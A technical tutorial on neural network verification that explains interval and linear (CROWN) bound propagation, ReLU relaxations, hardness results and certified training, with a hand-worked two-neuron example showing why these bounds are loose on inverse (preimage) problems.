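# Cheap bound propagation for the neurons of a neural network, and why it falls short on inverse verification problems

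## What a verifier has to prove, and why it needs bounds on every neuron

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a requirement on every input in some set. The requirement might be that an image classifier keeps its answer when each pixel changes a little, or that a controller never steers a vehicle into an obstacle. The set usually holds infinitely many inputs, so a verifier (the program that attempts the proof) cannot run the network on each one. Instead, it uses bounds, which are numbers that the values inside the network provably never cross. Bound propagation computes these with little computation by starting from a known region of inputs and passing bounds from layer to layer towards the output. In an inverse problem, the output is restricted and the inputs are unknown. Bound propagation still gives correct bounds there, but they are often too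 loose to be useful.

### Forward and inverse problems

A feedforward ReLU network passes an input vector x through a sequence of layers. Each neuron computes its pre-activation, z, by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In matrix form, a layer computes z = Wa + b, where a holds the previous layer's outputs. A hidden neuron then applies the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer has no ReLU, so its pre-activations are the network's output f(x).

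The forward problem fixes a region C of inputs and asks how small a linear function of the output can get:

minimise cᵀf(x) over all x in C.

The usual example is the robustness of a classifier, which computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, take C to be a neighbourhood of one input, such as all images whose pixels each differ from those of a given image by at most ε. The vector c has a 1 for the correct class and a −1 for a rival class. If the minimum is positive for every rival, the network assigns the correct class to every image in the neighbourhood.

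To prove this, a verifier needs only a positive lower bound on the minimum, not its exact value. A negative lower bound is inconclusive, since the true minimum may still be positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calls a verifier incomplete if it can end in this undecided state, and complete if it always decides given enough time. Both kinds must be sound, meaning that whatever they report as proved is true. A sound lower bound never exceeds the true minimum, and a sound upper bound never falls below the true maximum. Bound propagation is sound by construction, but it gains speed by accepting looser bounds.

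The inverse problem swaps the roles of input and output. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, state it as

minimise cᵀx over all x in 𝒳 with Hf(x) + d ≤ 0.

Here 𝒳 is the set of permitted inputs, and the matrix H and vector d express the output constraint, a list of linear conditions on the output. One of the paper's examples is a simple controlled system with two state variables and an obstacle that covers the region [4.5, 5.0] × [−0.25, 0.25]. The function f, which includes the neural controller, maps the current state to the next one. Four inequalities, one for each side of the rectangle, constrain the next state to lie in the obstacle. The inputs whose outputs satisfy them are the states from which the system hits the obstacle one step later.

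The preimage is the set of all inputs in the domain whose outputs satisfy the constraint. Each choice of c in the inverse problem gives one flat boundary with the whole preimage on one side, and several such boundaries together enclose it. If the verifier has only a lower bound on the minimum, the boundary moves outwards, and the enclosure still contains the whole preimage. A set that contains the whole preimage is an over-approximation, and a set that lies inside it is an under-approximation.

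Which approximation is useful depends on the question. To avoid the obstacle, we need an over-approximation, because the set must contain every dangerous state. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that needs an under-approximation. Its network assigns positions to one of four parking lots, and the claim to prove is that it assigns at least 90% of the first lot's area to that lot. An over-approximation can't prove this, because it may include points that the network assigns to other lots.

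### A network small enough to check by hand

Take one input x in [−2, 2] and two hidden neurons with pre-activations z1 = x and z2 = x + 1. Two outputs are of interest, the sum and the difference of the neurons' outputs:

s = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), and d = ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1).

(The letter d stands for this difference from here on, except beside H, where it remains the constant vector of an output constraint.)

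Below x = −1, both neurons output zero, so s = d = 0. Between −1 and 0, only the second neuron is positive, so s = d = x + 1. From 0 upwards, s = 2x + 1, while d stays at 1 because both neurons grow at the same rate. The true ranges are therefore [0, 5] for s and [0, 1] for d.

One inverse problem on the same network is to find the inputs for which s ≥ 3, or −s + 3 ≤ 0 in standard form. The inequality 2x + 1 ≥ 3 gives x ≥ 1, so the preimage is [1, 2]. The interval [0.5, 2] over-approximates the preimage, and [1.5, 2] under-approximates it.

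### Why exact answers are out of reach in general

Exact verifiers go through a network piece by piece, much as this calculation did. Once the sign of every pre-activation is fixed, each ReLU is either the zero function or the identity, and the whole network is linear. The question can then be answered quickly by solving a linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear inequalities. But a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ sign combinations, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex*. In the small network, only three of the four combinations can occur, because z1 cannot be positive while z2 is negative. Katz and colleagues tested their solver on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. According to Salman and colleagues, on a network of this size that solver can take several hours to find the smallest disturbance to a single example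 that changes the network's answer.

A cleverer algorithm might avoid the enumeration on some networks, but probably not on all of them. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies given linear conditions while its output satisfies other given linear conditions. Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in the proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

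One half of the proof must show that a correct guess can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues guessed the input itself, but did not show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each ReLU is on, then use a linear program for the rest.

The other half shows that a fast method would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard logic problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Each variable becomes an input of the network. A few neurons compute 1 for a clause that holds and 0 for one that fails, and a final sum counts the clauses that hold. Since inputs are real numbers, the construction also has to exclude values such as 0.4. It uses the expression ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which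 equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. (The original proof's version allowed every value between 0 and 1.) The output constraint requires all these expressions to be zero and the count to equal the number of clauses, which is possible exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Sälzer and Lange prove the same hardness even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. In their construction, the inputs range over [0, 1] and the output is at most n/2, where n is now the number of logical variables. The output reaches n/2 only if the formula has a solution. Finding the exact maximum of one output over a box, which is a forward problem, is therefore already hard, and so is deciding whether a preimage is empty. Describing the whole preimage exactly is at least as hard. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) gives the complexity of this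 task as #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, rather than just deciding whether one exists.

These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz and colleagues report that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs during its search. Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to the number of ReLUs, showing that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit. A verifier uses bounds to settle the signs of neurons in advance, and each sign it settles removes one choice from the search.

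### Three cases of a ReLU, and the triangle

Suppose a verifier has numbers l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u for every input in the region. Such plain numbers are concrete bounds, and those on the pre-activations of the hidden layers are the intermediate bounds. They sort the neurons into three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive and its output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active and its output is z.
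- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, and the bounds do not reveal which linear piece applies.

In the small network z1 lies in [−2, 2] and z2 in [−1, 3], so both neurons are unstable.

For unstable neurons an incomplete verifier uses a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that contains every true behaviour of the network and possibly some false ones. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaces the equation a = ReLU(z) by three inequalities:

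a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The third inequality keeps the output on or below the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Together the three inequalities define a triangle, and the ReLU's graph forms two of its sides. Salman and colleagues note that no smaller convex set contains that graph, so this is the tightest convex relaxation for one neuron taken alone. Because all three inequalities are linear, a linear program can handle the whole relaxed network at once.

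How much falsehood does the triangle admit? For z ≤ 0 the true output is 0, and the upper line lies above it by u(z − l)/(u − l), which grows as z rises to 0. For z ≥ 0 the true output is z, and the distance is −l(u − z)/(u − l), which shrinks as z rises further. The largest gap is therefore at z = 0, where it equals

−ul/(u − l).

For symmetric bounds [−r, r], the gap is r/2. It grows whenever u rises or l falls, so wider bounds always give a worse relaxation. In the example, the gap is 1 for the first neuron and 0.75 for the second.

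At x = 0, the pre-activation z2 is 1, so the second neuron's true output is 1, but its upper line allows 3(1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. The first neuron may output 0 there, so the relaxation allows d = 1.5. At x = −1, the first neuron's true output is 0, but its upper line allows 0.5, so d can fall to −0.5. These are the extremes, so a linear program over the two triangles returns [−0.5, 1.5], although the true value of d stays in [0, 1].

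If the network and the input region x in [−2, 2] stay the same but the verifier uses looser, still correct intermediate bounds, [−4, 4] for z1 and [−3, 5] for z2, the gaps grow to 2 and 1.875. The same linear program now returns [−1.5, 2.5]. In a deeper network the looseness spreads, because a loose relaxation of one layer widens the bounds of the next, which loosens that layer's relaxation too.

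Better intermediate bounds cannot remove all of the error. With the exact ranges of z1 and z2, the answer was still [−0.5, 1.5], because each triangle describes its neuron separately. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives this as the reason the triangle is not the tightest convex relaxation of a layer with several neurons. Relaxing both neurons jointly to a convex set could give [0, 1] here.

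Exact methods also need intermediate bounds. A common encoding gives each ReLU a 0-or-1 variable that selects which of its two linear pieces applies. Sälzer and Lange explain that the inequalities containing this variable use constants that must be at least as large as any value the pre-activation can take in either direction.

Finding the best bounds on a hidden neuron itself requires solving two verification problems, one for the minimum of its pre-activation and one for the maximum. Salman and colleagues observe that a practical network can have millions of neurons. For this reason, according to *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), verifiers mainly use rough estimates of the intermediate bounds. Ehlers gets his initial bounds from interval arithmetic, which passes a separate interval for each neuron through the network.

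### Three meanings of "backward"

The literature on inverse problems uses the word "backward" in three senses. One is the order of calculation in back-substitution. The verifier writes a linear bound on the output in terms of the last hidden layer, rewrites it in terms of the layer before, and continues until the bound depends only on the input. Zhang and colleagues call this the "backward mode" of linear bound computation. The input region is known from the start, so this is still a forward problem.

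For a controlled system, the inverse problem is to find the earlier states that lead to a target set of states at a later time. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) describes a procedure that starts from the target set and works backward one time step at a time.

The remaining sense of "backward" is from outputs to inputs, which is the inverse problem itself. It does not require the network to control anything or any time to pass. A preimage of the label "parking lot 1" is backward only in this sense.

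*Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) looks for the states that enter a target set one step later. It first ignores the network and computes a box of states from which some permitted control action would reach the target. It then bounds the controller's output over that box with CROWN, which works by back-substitution. Finally, it looks for states that reach the target under some action within those bounds. The question goes backward in time and from outputs to inputs, but bounding the neurons is an ordinary forward calculation over a known box. The 2021 paper on neural feedback loops warns that the relaxation of the network can be loose if the box is large. Kotha and colleagues treat the controller and system together as one network f, so that a step back in time is a preimage under f, and they use the output constraint to tighten the bounds on the neurons.

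## Propagating intervals from the input forward

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the layer-by-layer interval arithmetic that Ehlers uses for his initial bounds. Together, the intervals of a layer's neurons form a box. A box has a centre c and a radius r, both vectors with one entry per neuron, and the value of neuron j lies between cⱼ − rⱼ and cⱼ + rⱼ. (In this section c is always a centre, not the vector of an objective.)

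### The two steps of a layer

Suppose the inputs a of a layer z = Wa + b lie in the box with centre c and radius r. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compute the box for z as

new centre = Wc + b,  new radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. The absolute values are there because input j can differ from its centre by rⱼ in either direction, which changes neuron i by at most |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ. Neuron i reaches the end of its interval when all these changes have the same sign.

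The activation step applies the activation function to both ends of the interval. ReLU never decreases, so if z lies in [l, u], then ReLU(z) lies in [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule holds for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid. The next layer takes the midpoint of the new interval as its centre and half the width as its radius.

Soundness follows by induction over the layers. Any input x in the region lies in the first box. If the values a that x produces in some layer lie in that layer's box, then each aⱼ differs from cⱼ by at most rⱼ. Then Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ(aⱼ − cⱼ) lies between −Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ and Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|rⱼ, which puts each pre-activation in the next layer within its interval. Applying ReLU to the pre-activation and to both ends of its interval preserves their order. Every neuron's value, including each output, therefore lies in its interval.

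Running the network on one input takes one matrix product per layer. IBP takes two, Wc and |W|r, so Gowal and colleagues estimate that it needs about as much computation as two forward passes. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) writes the affine step without centres. Its lower bound for z combines positive weights with the inputs' lower bounds and negative weights with their upper bounds. This form gives the same bounds but needs four matrix products to compute both the lower and the upper one. Either form gives the intermediate bounds of every hidden neuron in a single pass.

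Gowal and colleagues timed training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For their smallest network, one pass over the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with interval bounds, and two minutes with a competing method that uses a tighter relaxation.

### Exact for the sum, loose for the difference

In the small network, the input interval [−2, 2] has centre 0 and radius 2. Both first-layer weights are 1, so z1 has centre 0, z2 has centre 1, and both have radius 2. The resulting intervals, [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], are exact. ReLU turns them into [0, 2] and [0, 3], with centres 1 and 1.5 and radii 1 and 1.5.

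The sum s has weights 1 and 1, which gives centre 2.5 and radius 2.5. The difference d has weights −1 and 1, which gives centre 0.5 and again radius 2.5. IBP therefore returns

s in [0, 5],  d in [−2, 3].

The interval for s is exact because both neurons are largest at x = 2 and both are zero for x ≤ −1. The interval for d is five times as wide as the true range [0, 1]. Both neurons depend on the same x, but IBP keeps a separate interval for each, so it allows every value of one neuron to occur with every value of the other. For d to equal 3, the second neuron would have to output 3 while the first outputs 0, but the second outputs 3 only at x = 2, where the first outputs 2. For d to equal −2, the first would have to output 2 while the second outputs 0, and no input produces that pair either. Linear bounds keep the dependence on x and give a narrower range for d.

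Suppose another layer applies ReLU to d. Since d is never negative, that neuron is active on the whole region. But with bounds of −2 and 3, a verifier has to treat it as unstable. An exact method then has to decide one more sign, and the triangle relaxation has a gap of 2 · 3/5 = 1.2, even though the neuron needs no relaxation.

We can avoid some of the loss when one linear step directly follows another. Suppose s and d are the scores of two classes, and we want to prove that s is never smaller than d. Subtracting their intervals gives only s − d ≥ 0 − 3 = −3. But ReLU(z2) cancels in s − d, which leaves 2ReLU(z1), and the interval [0, 2] for ReLU(z1) then gives the exact range [0, 4]. Gowal and colleagues apply this in general by merging the subtraction of two scores into the weights of the last layer, which gave a small but consistent improvement in their training experiments. The same algebra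 cannot tighten the interval for d, because the two copies of x that should cancel are inside separate ReLUs.

### How the radius grows with the region and with depth

If the input region is [−ρ, ρ] with ρ at least 1, the true range of d is [0, 1], but IBP returns [−ρ, ρ + 1]. Doubling the region from [−2, 2] to [−4, 4] increases the width of IBP's interval for d from 5 to 9.

Unstable neurons are not needed for this to happen. On the region [0, 2], both hidden neurons are active and d equals 1 everywhere, yet the interval for d is [−1, 3]. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, isolate this effect by studying networks without any activation functions. If every input has radius ε and the weight matrices are W₁ to W_L, the output radii are

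exact: |W_L ⋯ W₁|ε,  by intervals: |W_L| ⋯ |W₁|ε,

where ε now stands for the vector of input radii. In the exact formula, terms with opposite signs can cancel before the absolute value. For d on [0, 2], the products of weights along the two paths from x are −1 and 1. Their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 2.

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the ratio of the exact radius to the interval radius, so a tightness of 1 means that the interval is exact. They calculate it for linear networks with random, normally distributed weights, the usual state of a network before training. For two layers, the ratio of the expected radii falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of hidden neurons. This is because the exact radius involves a sum of n terms with random signs, whose typical size grows like √n, whereas the interval radius adds n positive terms, whose sum grows like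 n. At n = 500 the ratio is about 0.056, so the interval is on average about 18 times too wide.

The losses multiply with more layers. For L layers with at least n neurons each, the ratio is at most the two-layer ratio raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers of 500 neurons would give at most 0.056³, or less than 0.0002. Mao and colleagues find that the ratio for wide two-layer ReLU networks is only about √2 times the ratio for linear ones. They also measured randomly initialised convolutional networks and found that the ratio fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

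### What is possible for intervals, and what is not

These results describe typical weights. A different network might compute nearly the same function while allowing interval propagation to give tighter bounds, and several theorems concern whether such a network exists.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that, for any continuous function on a bounded domain and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. The construction divides the function's range into thin levels. For each level, a small network outputs 0 where the function is well below it and 1 where the function is well above it, and the final output adds these up. All the terms are smallest where the function is smallest and largest where it is largest, so their sum behaves like s rather than d.

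Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove a limit using only three data points. The network should be negative at −2, positive at 0 and negative at 2. The function 1 − |x|, written as the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), has the right sign at every distance below 1 from each point. On the interval [−ε, ε] its true minimum is 1 − ε, but IBP gives 1 − 2ε because it allows both ReLUs to equal ε at once. IBP can therefore prove this network robust around the middle point only for ε below 0.5.

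No other ReLU network allows an interval proof at every radius below 1 either. If the signs are right at every distance below 1, the output must be 0 at both −1 and 1 by continuity. Mirman and colleagues show that when a network gives the same output at two different inputs, there is an interval [a, b] strictly between them for which IBP's output interval contains that value. So for some [a, b] strictly between −1 and 1, the output interval contains 0. Some radius below 1 around the middle point covers [a, b], and the interval proof fails at that radius.

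The two theorems are compatible. For any fixed radius below 1, the approximation theorem provides a network approximating 1 − |x| that intervals can verify at that radius. The three-point impossibility theorem only rules out a single network that works for all of these radii. Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a verifier proves robust and correctly classified, was then about 60%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. The three-point theorem alone seems too weak to explain this gap, since such benchmarks fix a radius in advance.

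A second result by Mirman and colleagues does cover fixed radii, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The data points are 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1. The network must output the exact label at each point and keep the label's sign within a distance α of the point, where α is at most 1. Interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network once there are ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points (nine for α = 0.5). To alternate in sign, the output needs ReLUs with opposing slopes. The output depends on the signed sum of these slopes, but the interval radius depends on the sum of their absolute values, which accumulates along the line of points.

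A second hidden layer removes this obstacle. According to Mirman and colleagues, *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) proves that two hidden layers are enough for interval-friendly approximation and shows that translating an arbitrary network into such a form is NP-hard. A verifier given a finished network therefore has no efficient general way to use these existence theorems.

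### Training a network to suit intervals

A network can be trained from the start to have tighter interval bounds. Gowal and colleagues add a second term to the usual loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. For each training image, they propagate the box of all images within ε of it and form the worst scores that the intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. The second term is the usual loss computed on these scores. Because the bounds are simple functions of the weights, gradient descent can reduce this term by narrowing the intervals. Training starts with both ε and the second term's coefficient at zero, then raises them slowly. The method performed worse without the gradual increase in ε.

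On the resulting networks, intervals did almost as well as a solver that needs far more computation. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP alone proved that the error rate under any permitted disturbance was at most 8.21%, and the solver lowered this bound only to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the figures were 68.44% and 67.96%. The gap was larger at 2/255, where they were 55.88% and 49.98%. For ordinarily trained networks, even the solver found only trivial bounds within its time limit.

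Mao and colleagues measured how training changes tightness. They estimated the ratio for boxes around test images, using boxes so small that no ReLU switches between its linear pieces. The table gives their results for one four-layer architecture on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training uses no interval bounds and trains on images that an attack has altered to raise the loss. SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around such an altered image.

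| Training | ε | Tightness | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | not given |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

A tightness of 0.001 means the interval is about a thousand times too wide. The table has no row for ordinary training, but Mao and colleagues found that adversarial training barely affects tightness, so the intervals for ordinary networks are probably about as loose. Such networks are also hard to verify with stronger methods. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially at 2/255. It resisted a strong attack on 72.41% of the images, but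 a complete verifier could not prove it robust on any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Ten images are too few to estimate the verifier's success rate precisely, but they suggest it is low.

High tightness reduces accuracy because it restricts the weights. In a two-layer linear network, intervals are exact for every box only if the weight products along all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. The output s meets this condition, but d does not. Mao and colleagues show that if a network with n inputs and n outputs meets the condition and has no zero weights, only 2n − 1 of the n² signs in its combined weight matrix can be chosen freely. Such a network lacks most of the cancellations that ordinary networks use.

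Mao and colleagues report that training with tighter bounds consistently produces worse networks than training with looser ones. They cite earlier work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that tighter bounds create. The leading methods instead weaken the interval term. SABR uses its smaller box, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the interval loss and the adversarial loss. Neither method's loss is a sound bound, so a separate verifier has to prove robustness after training.

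Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned these methods under equal conditions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP reached 64.54% certified and 79.87% ordinary accuracy, compared with 55.99% and 69.18% for plain IBP. At 8/255, their certified accuracies were nearly equal, at 35.27% for MTL-IBP and 35.35% for plain IBP, while their ordinary accuracies were 54.18% and 50.98%. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has been marginal since the first interval-trained networks. Melis and colleagues report slightly higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, for a method that also trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained one.

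All the figures from Kaulen and colleagues are somewhat optimistic because they tuned on the test images, as is common in the field. When they tuned on separate images at 2/255, every method did worse. The certified accuracies also depend on a complete verifier. Using only CROWN's linear bounds, they certified 50.09% of the images for a network trained with a published MTL-IBP configuration. MTL-IBP's inventors report 63.24% for that configuration with complete verification. Methods that use little compute can therefore fall well short of what is provable, even on networks trained partly with interval bounds. These results are for small boxes around single images, whereas an inverse problem usually starts from a much larger region.

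## Propagating linear bounds by back-substitution

Interval propagation gave too wide a range for d because it reduced each hidden neuron to two numbers, discarding the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions, and computes numerical bounds only after rewriting these as functions of the input. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a version called CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and DeepPoly followed in 2019. Salman and colleagues describe the two as the same procedure, and Wang and colleagues report a single set of results for both.

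### Two lines for each neuron

Inactive and active neurons are already linear and need no approximation. For an unstable neuron with concrete bounds l and u, the method encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The upper line is the top side of the triangle relaxation. The lower line passes through the origin with a slope α that the verifier can choose, and it must lie on or below the ReLU. For z ≥ 0, this holds when α is at most 1, because then αz ≤ z. For z ≤ 0, it holds when α is at least 0, because then αz ≤ 0. Every slope in [0, 1] is therefore sound, and each neuron can have a different one. A slope of 1.5 would not be sound, since the line would reach 1.5 at z = 1, where the ReLU is only 1.

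The triangle has two lower sides, with slopes 0 and 1. Using a single lower line is less precise, but it lets the verifier replace a neuron with one linear expression and continue with ordinary algebra. Only the upper line depends on l and u, since αz never exceeds the ReLU.

The sign of a neuron's coefficient determines which line replaces it. In a lower bound on a weighted sum, each replacement must decrease the sum or leave it unchanged. We therefore use the neuron's lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. For an upper bound, we make the opposite choices.

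### From the output back to the input

Let the hidden layers k = 1 to m compute zₖ = Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ and aₖ = ReLU(zₖ), with a₀ = x. The output is f(x) = Waₘ + b. Here zₖ is the vector for the whole of layer k, while z1 and z2 still denote the two neurons of the small network. The aim is to find a lower bound on cᵀf(x), where c is still the objective vector.

In terms of the last hidden layer, cᵀf(x) is exactly Aₘaₘ + cᵀb, with the row of coefficients Aₘ = cᵀW. The verifier now replaces every ReLU in that layer by a line. It puts the slopes on the diagonal of a matrix Dₖ and the constant terms in a vector tₖ:

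| Neuron j of layer k | Slope in Dₖ | Constant in tₖ |
|---|---:|---:|
| inactive (u ≤ 0) | 0 | 0 |
| active (l ≥ 0) | 1 | 0 |
| unstable, coefficient in Aₖ not negative | α | 0 |
| unstable, coefficient in Aₖ negative | u/(u − l) | −ul/(u − l) |

After this replacement, Aₖaₖ is at least Aₖ(Dₖzₖ + tₖ). Writing zₖ in terms of the previous layer gives new coefficients and an addition to the constant:

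Aₖ₋₁ = AₖDₖWₖ,  constant increases by Aₖ(Dₖbₖ + tₖ).

The verifier repeats this step for each earlier layer until only the input is left. The result is a linear lower bound that holds on the whole region:

cᵀf(x) ≥ A₀x + constant, with A₀ = cᵀW Dₘ Wₘ ⋯ D₁ W₁.

Each step either rewrites the expression exactly or lowers it, so the final lower bound is sound. The same recursion with the two sign conditions swapped gives an upper bound on cᵀf(x). *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) calls the procedure greedy back-substitution because it processes one layer at a time instead of solving for all layers together.

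*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that the matrix Dₖ depends on the sign of each coefficient in Aₖ and on the bounds l and u for each neuron in layer k. The coefficients come from the later layers during the substitution itself, but the verifier must have the bounds before it starts. Bounding the output therefore requires intermediate bounds for all hidden layers, while bounding a neuron in layer 3 requires them only for layers 1 and 2. Bounding the pre-activations of the first layer requires none, because they are linear functions of the input.

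The last step is concretisation. Over a box, a linear function is smallest when each input with a positive coefficient takes the lower end of its interval and each input with a negative coefficient takes the upper end. If the box has centre x₀ and radius r, the minimum is

A₀x₀ − |A₀|r + constant,

and the maximum of a linear upper bound has a plus sign before the middle term. No solver is necessary. For regions defined by other distances, Zhang and colleagues give similar formulas. If x can lie anywhere within Euclidean distance ε of x₀, for example, ε times the Euclidean length of A₀ replaces |A₀|r.

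The input region can also be discrete. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) bounds the output of text classifiers when an attacker may replace up to a given number of words with synonyms. Each word contributes a term to the linear bound, and a dynamic program finds the permitted replacements that minimize the total.

As in the exact radius formula for linear networks, the term |A₀|r takes absolute values only after the matrices are multiplied, so terms of opposite sign can cancel. When no neuron is unstable, each Dₖ contains only zeros and ones, and the result is exact. On the region [0, 2], for example, back-substitution gives d = (x + 1) − x = 1.

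### The bounds on d

On the full region [−2, 2], both neurons are unstable, with z1 in [−2, 2] and z2 in [−1, 3]. Let α₁ and α₂ be their lower slopes. Written in terms of x, the lines are

α₁x ≤ ReLU(z1) ≤ 0.5x + 1,
α₂(x + 1) ≤ ReLU(z2) ≤ 0.75x + 1.5.

For an upper bound on d = ReLU(z2) − ReLU(z1), the second neuron gets its upper line and the first its lower line:

d ≤ 0.75x + 1.5 − α₁x = (0.75 − α₁)x + 1.5.

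The maximum over [−2, 2] is 1.5 + 2|0.75 − α₁|. For a lower bound, the lines swap:

d ≥ α₂(x + 1) − (0.5x + 1) = (α₂ − 0.5)x + α₂ − 1.

Its minimum is α₂ − 1 − 2|α₂ − 0.5|.

CROWN's usual rule sets both slopes to 1 here. The linear bounds are then −0.25x + 1.5 from above and 0.5x from below, which concretise to

d in [−1, 2].

This interval is three units wide, compared with five for interval propagation. The best slopes are α₁ = 0.75 for the upper bound and α₂ = 0.5 for the lower bound. In both cases the coefficient of x becomes zero, leaving

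d in [−0.5, 1.5].

If another layer applied ReLU to d, that neuron would still look unstable, but the largest gap in its triangle would fall from 1.2 with interval bounds to about 0.67 with CROWN's slopes and 0.375 with the best slopes.

Linear bounds can also be looser than intervals, as the sum s shows. Its upper bound is 1.25x + 2.5, whose maximum, 5, is exact. With both lower slopes equal to 1, its lower bound is 2x + 1, which falls to −3 at x = −2. Interval propagation gives the exact minimum, 0, because it keeps the lower bound of each ReLU's output at or above zero. Setting both lower slopes to 0 also gives the exact minimum for s, but the same slopes give [−2, 3] for d, which is no better than intervals. The best slope thus depends on both the neuron and the quantity being bounded. A verifier that computes both kinds of bounds can keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper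 bound, since all of them are sound.

### Rules for choosing the lower slope

Before CROWN, methods commonly made the two lines parallel by setting α = u/(u − l). Salman and colleagues list Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify as examples. Because both lines have the same slope, the sign of a coefficient affects only the constant term, so the upper and lower linear bounds on the output have the same coefficients. For d, these bounds are 0.25x + 1.5 and 0.25x − 0.25, which give the interval [−0.75, 2].

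CROWN and DeepPoly drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. Zhang and colleagues choose the lower slope that minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Over [l, u], that area is

αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2.

This expression is linear in α, so its minimum is at α = 0 or α = 1. Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u ≥ |l|, and to 0 otherwise. The lower bound is therefore the identity when the neuron's input range is mostly positive, and zero when it is mostly negative.

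For z1 in [−2, 2], the two squares are equal and every slope gives an area of 2. The rule of Zhang and colleagues chooses slope 1 in this case. Xu, Shi and colleagues choose slope 1 only if u > |l|, which would set the slope to 0 here and raise the upper bound on d from 2 to 3. Slopes with equal areas can therefore give different output bounds, because the area does not depend on how later layers combine the neurons.

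The table compares the choices on the small network. The best slopes do not appear as a single pair because they are chosen separately for each bound.

| Method | α₁ | α₂ | Bounds on d | Bounds on s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Intervals | – | – | [−2, 3] | [0, 5] |
| Lower slopes of zero | 0 | 0 | [−2, 3] | [0, 5] |
| Parallel lines | 0.5 | 0.75 | [−0.75, 2] | [−1.75, 5] |
| CROWN's rule | 1 | 1 | [−1, 2] | [−3, 5] |
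| Best slopes for each bound | varies | varies | [−0.5, 1.5] | [0, 5] |
| True range | – | – | [0, 1] | [0, 5] |

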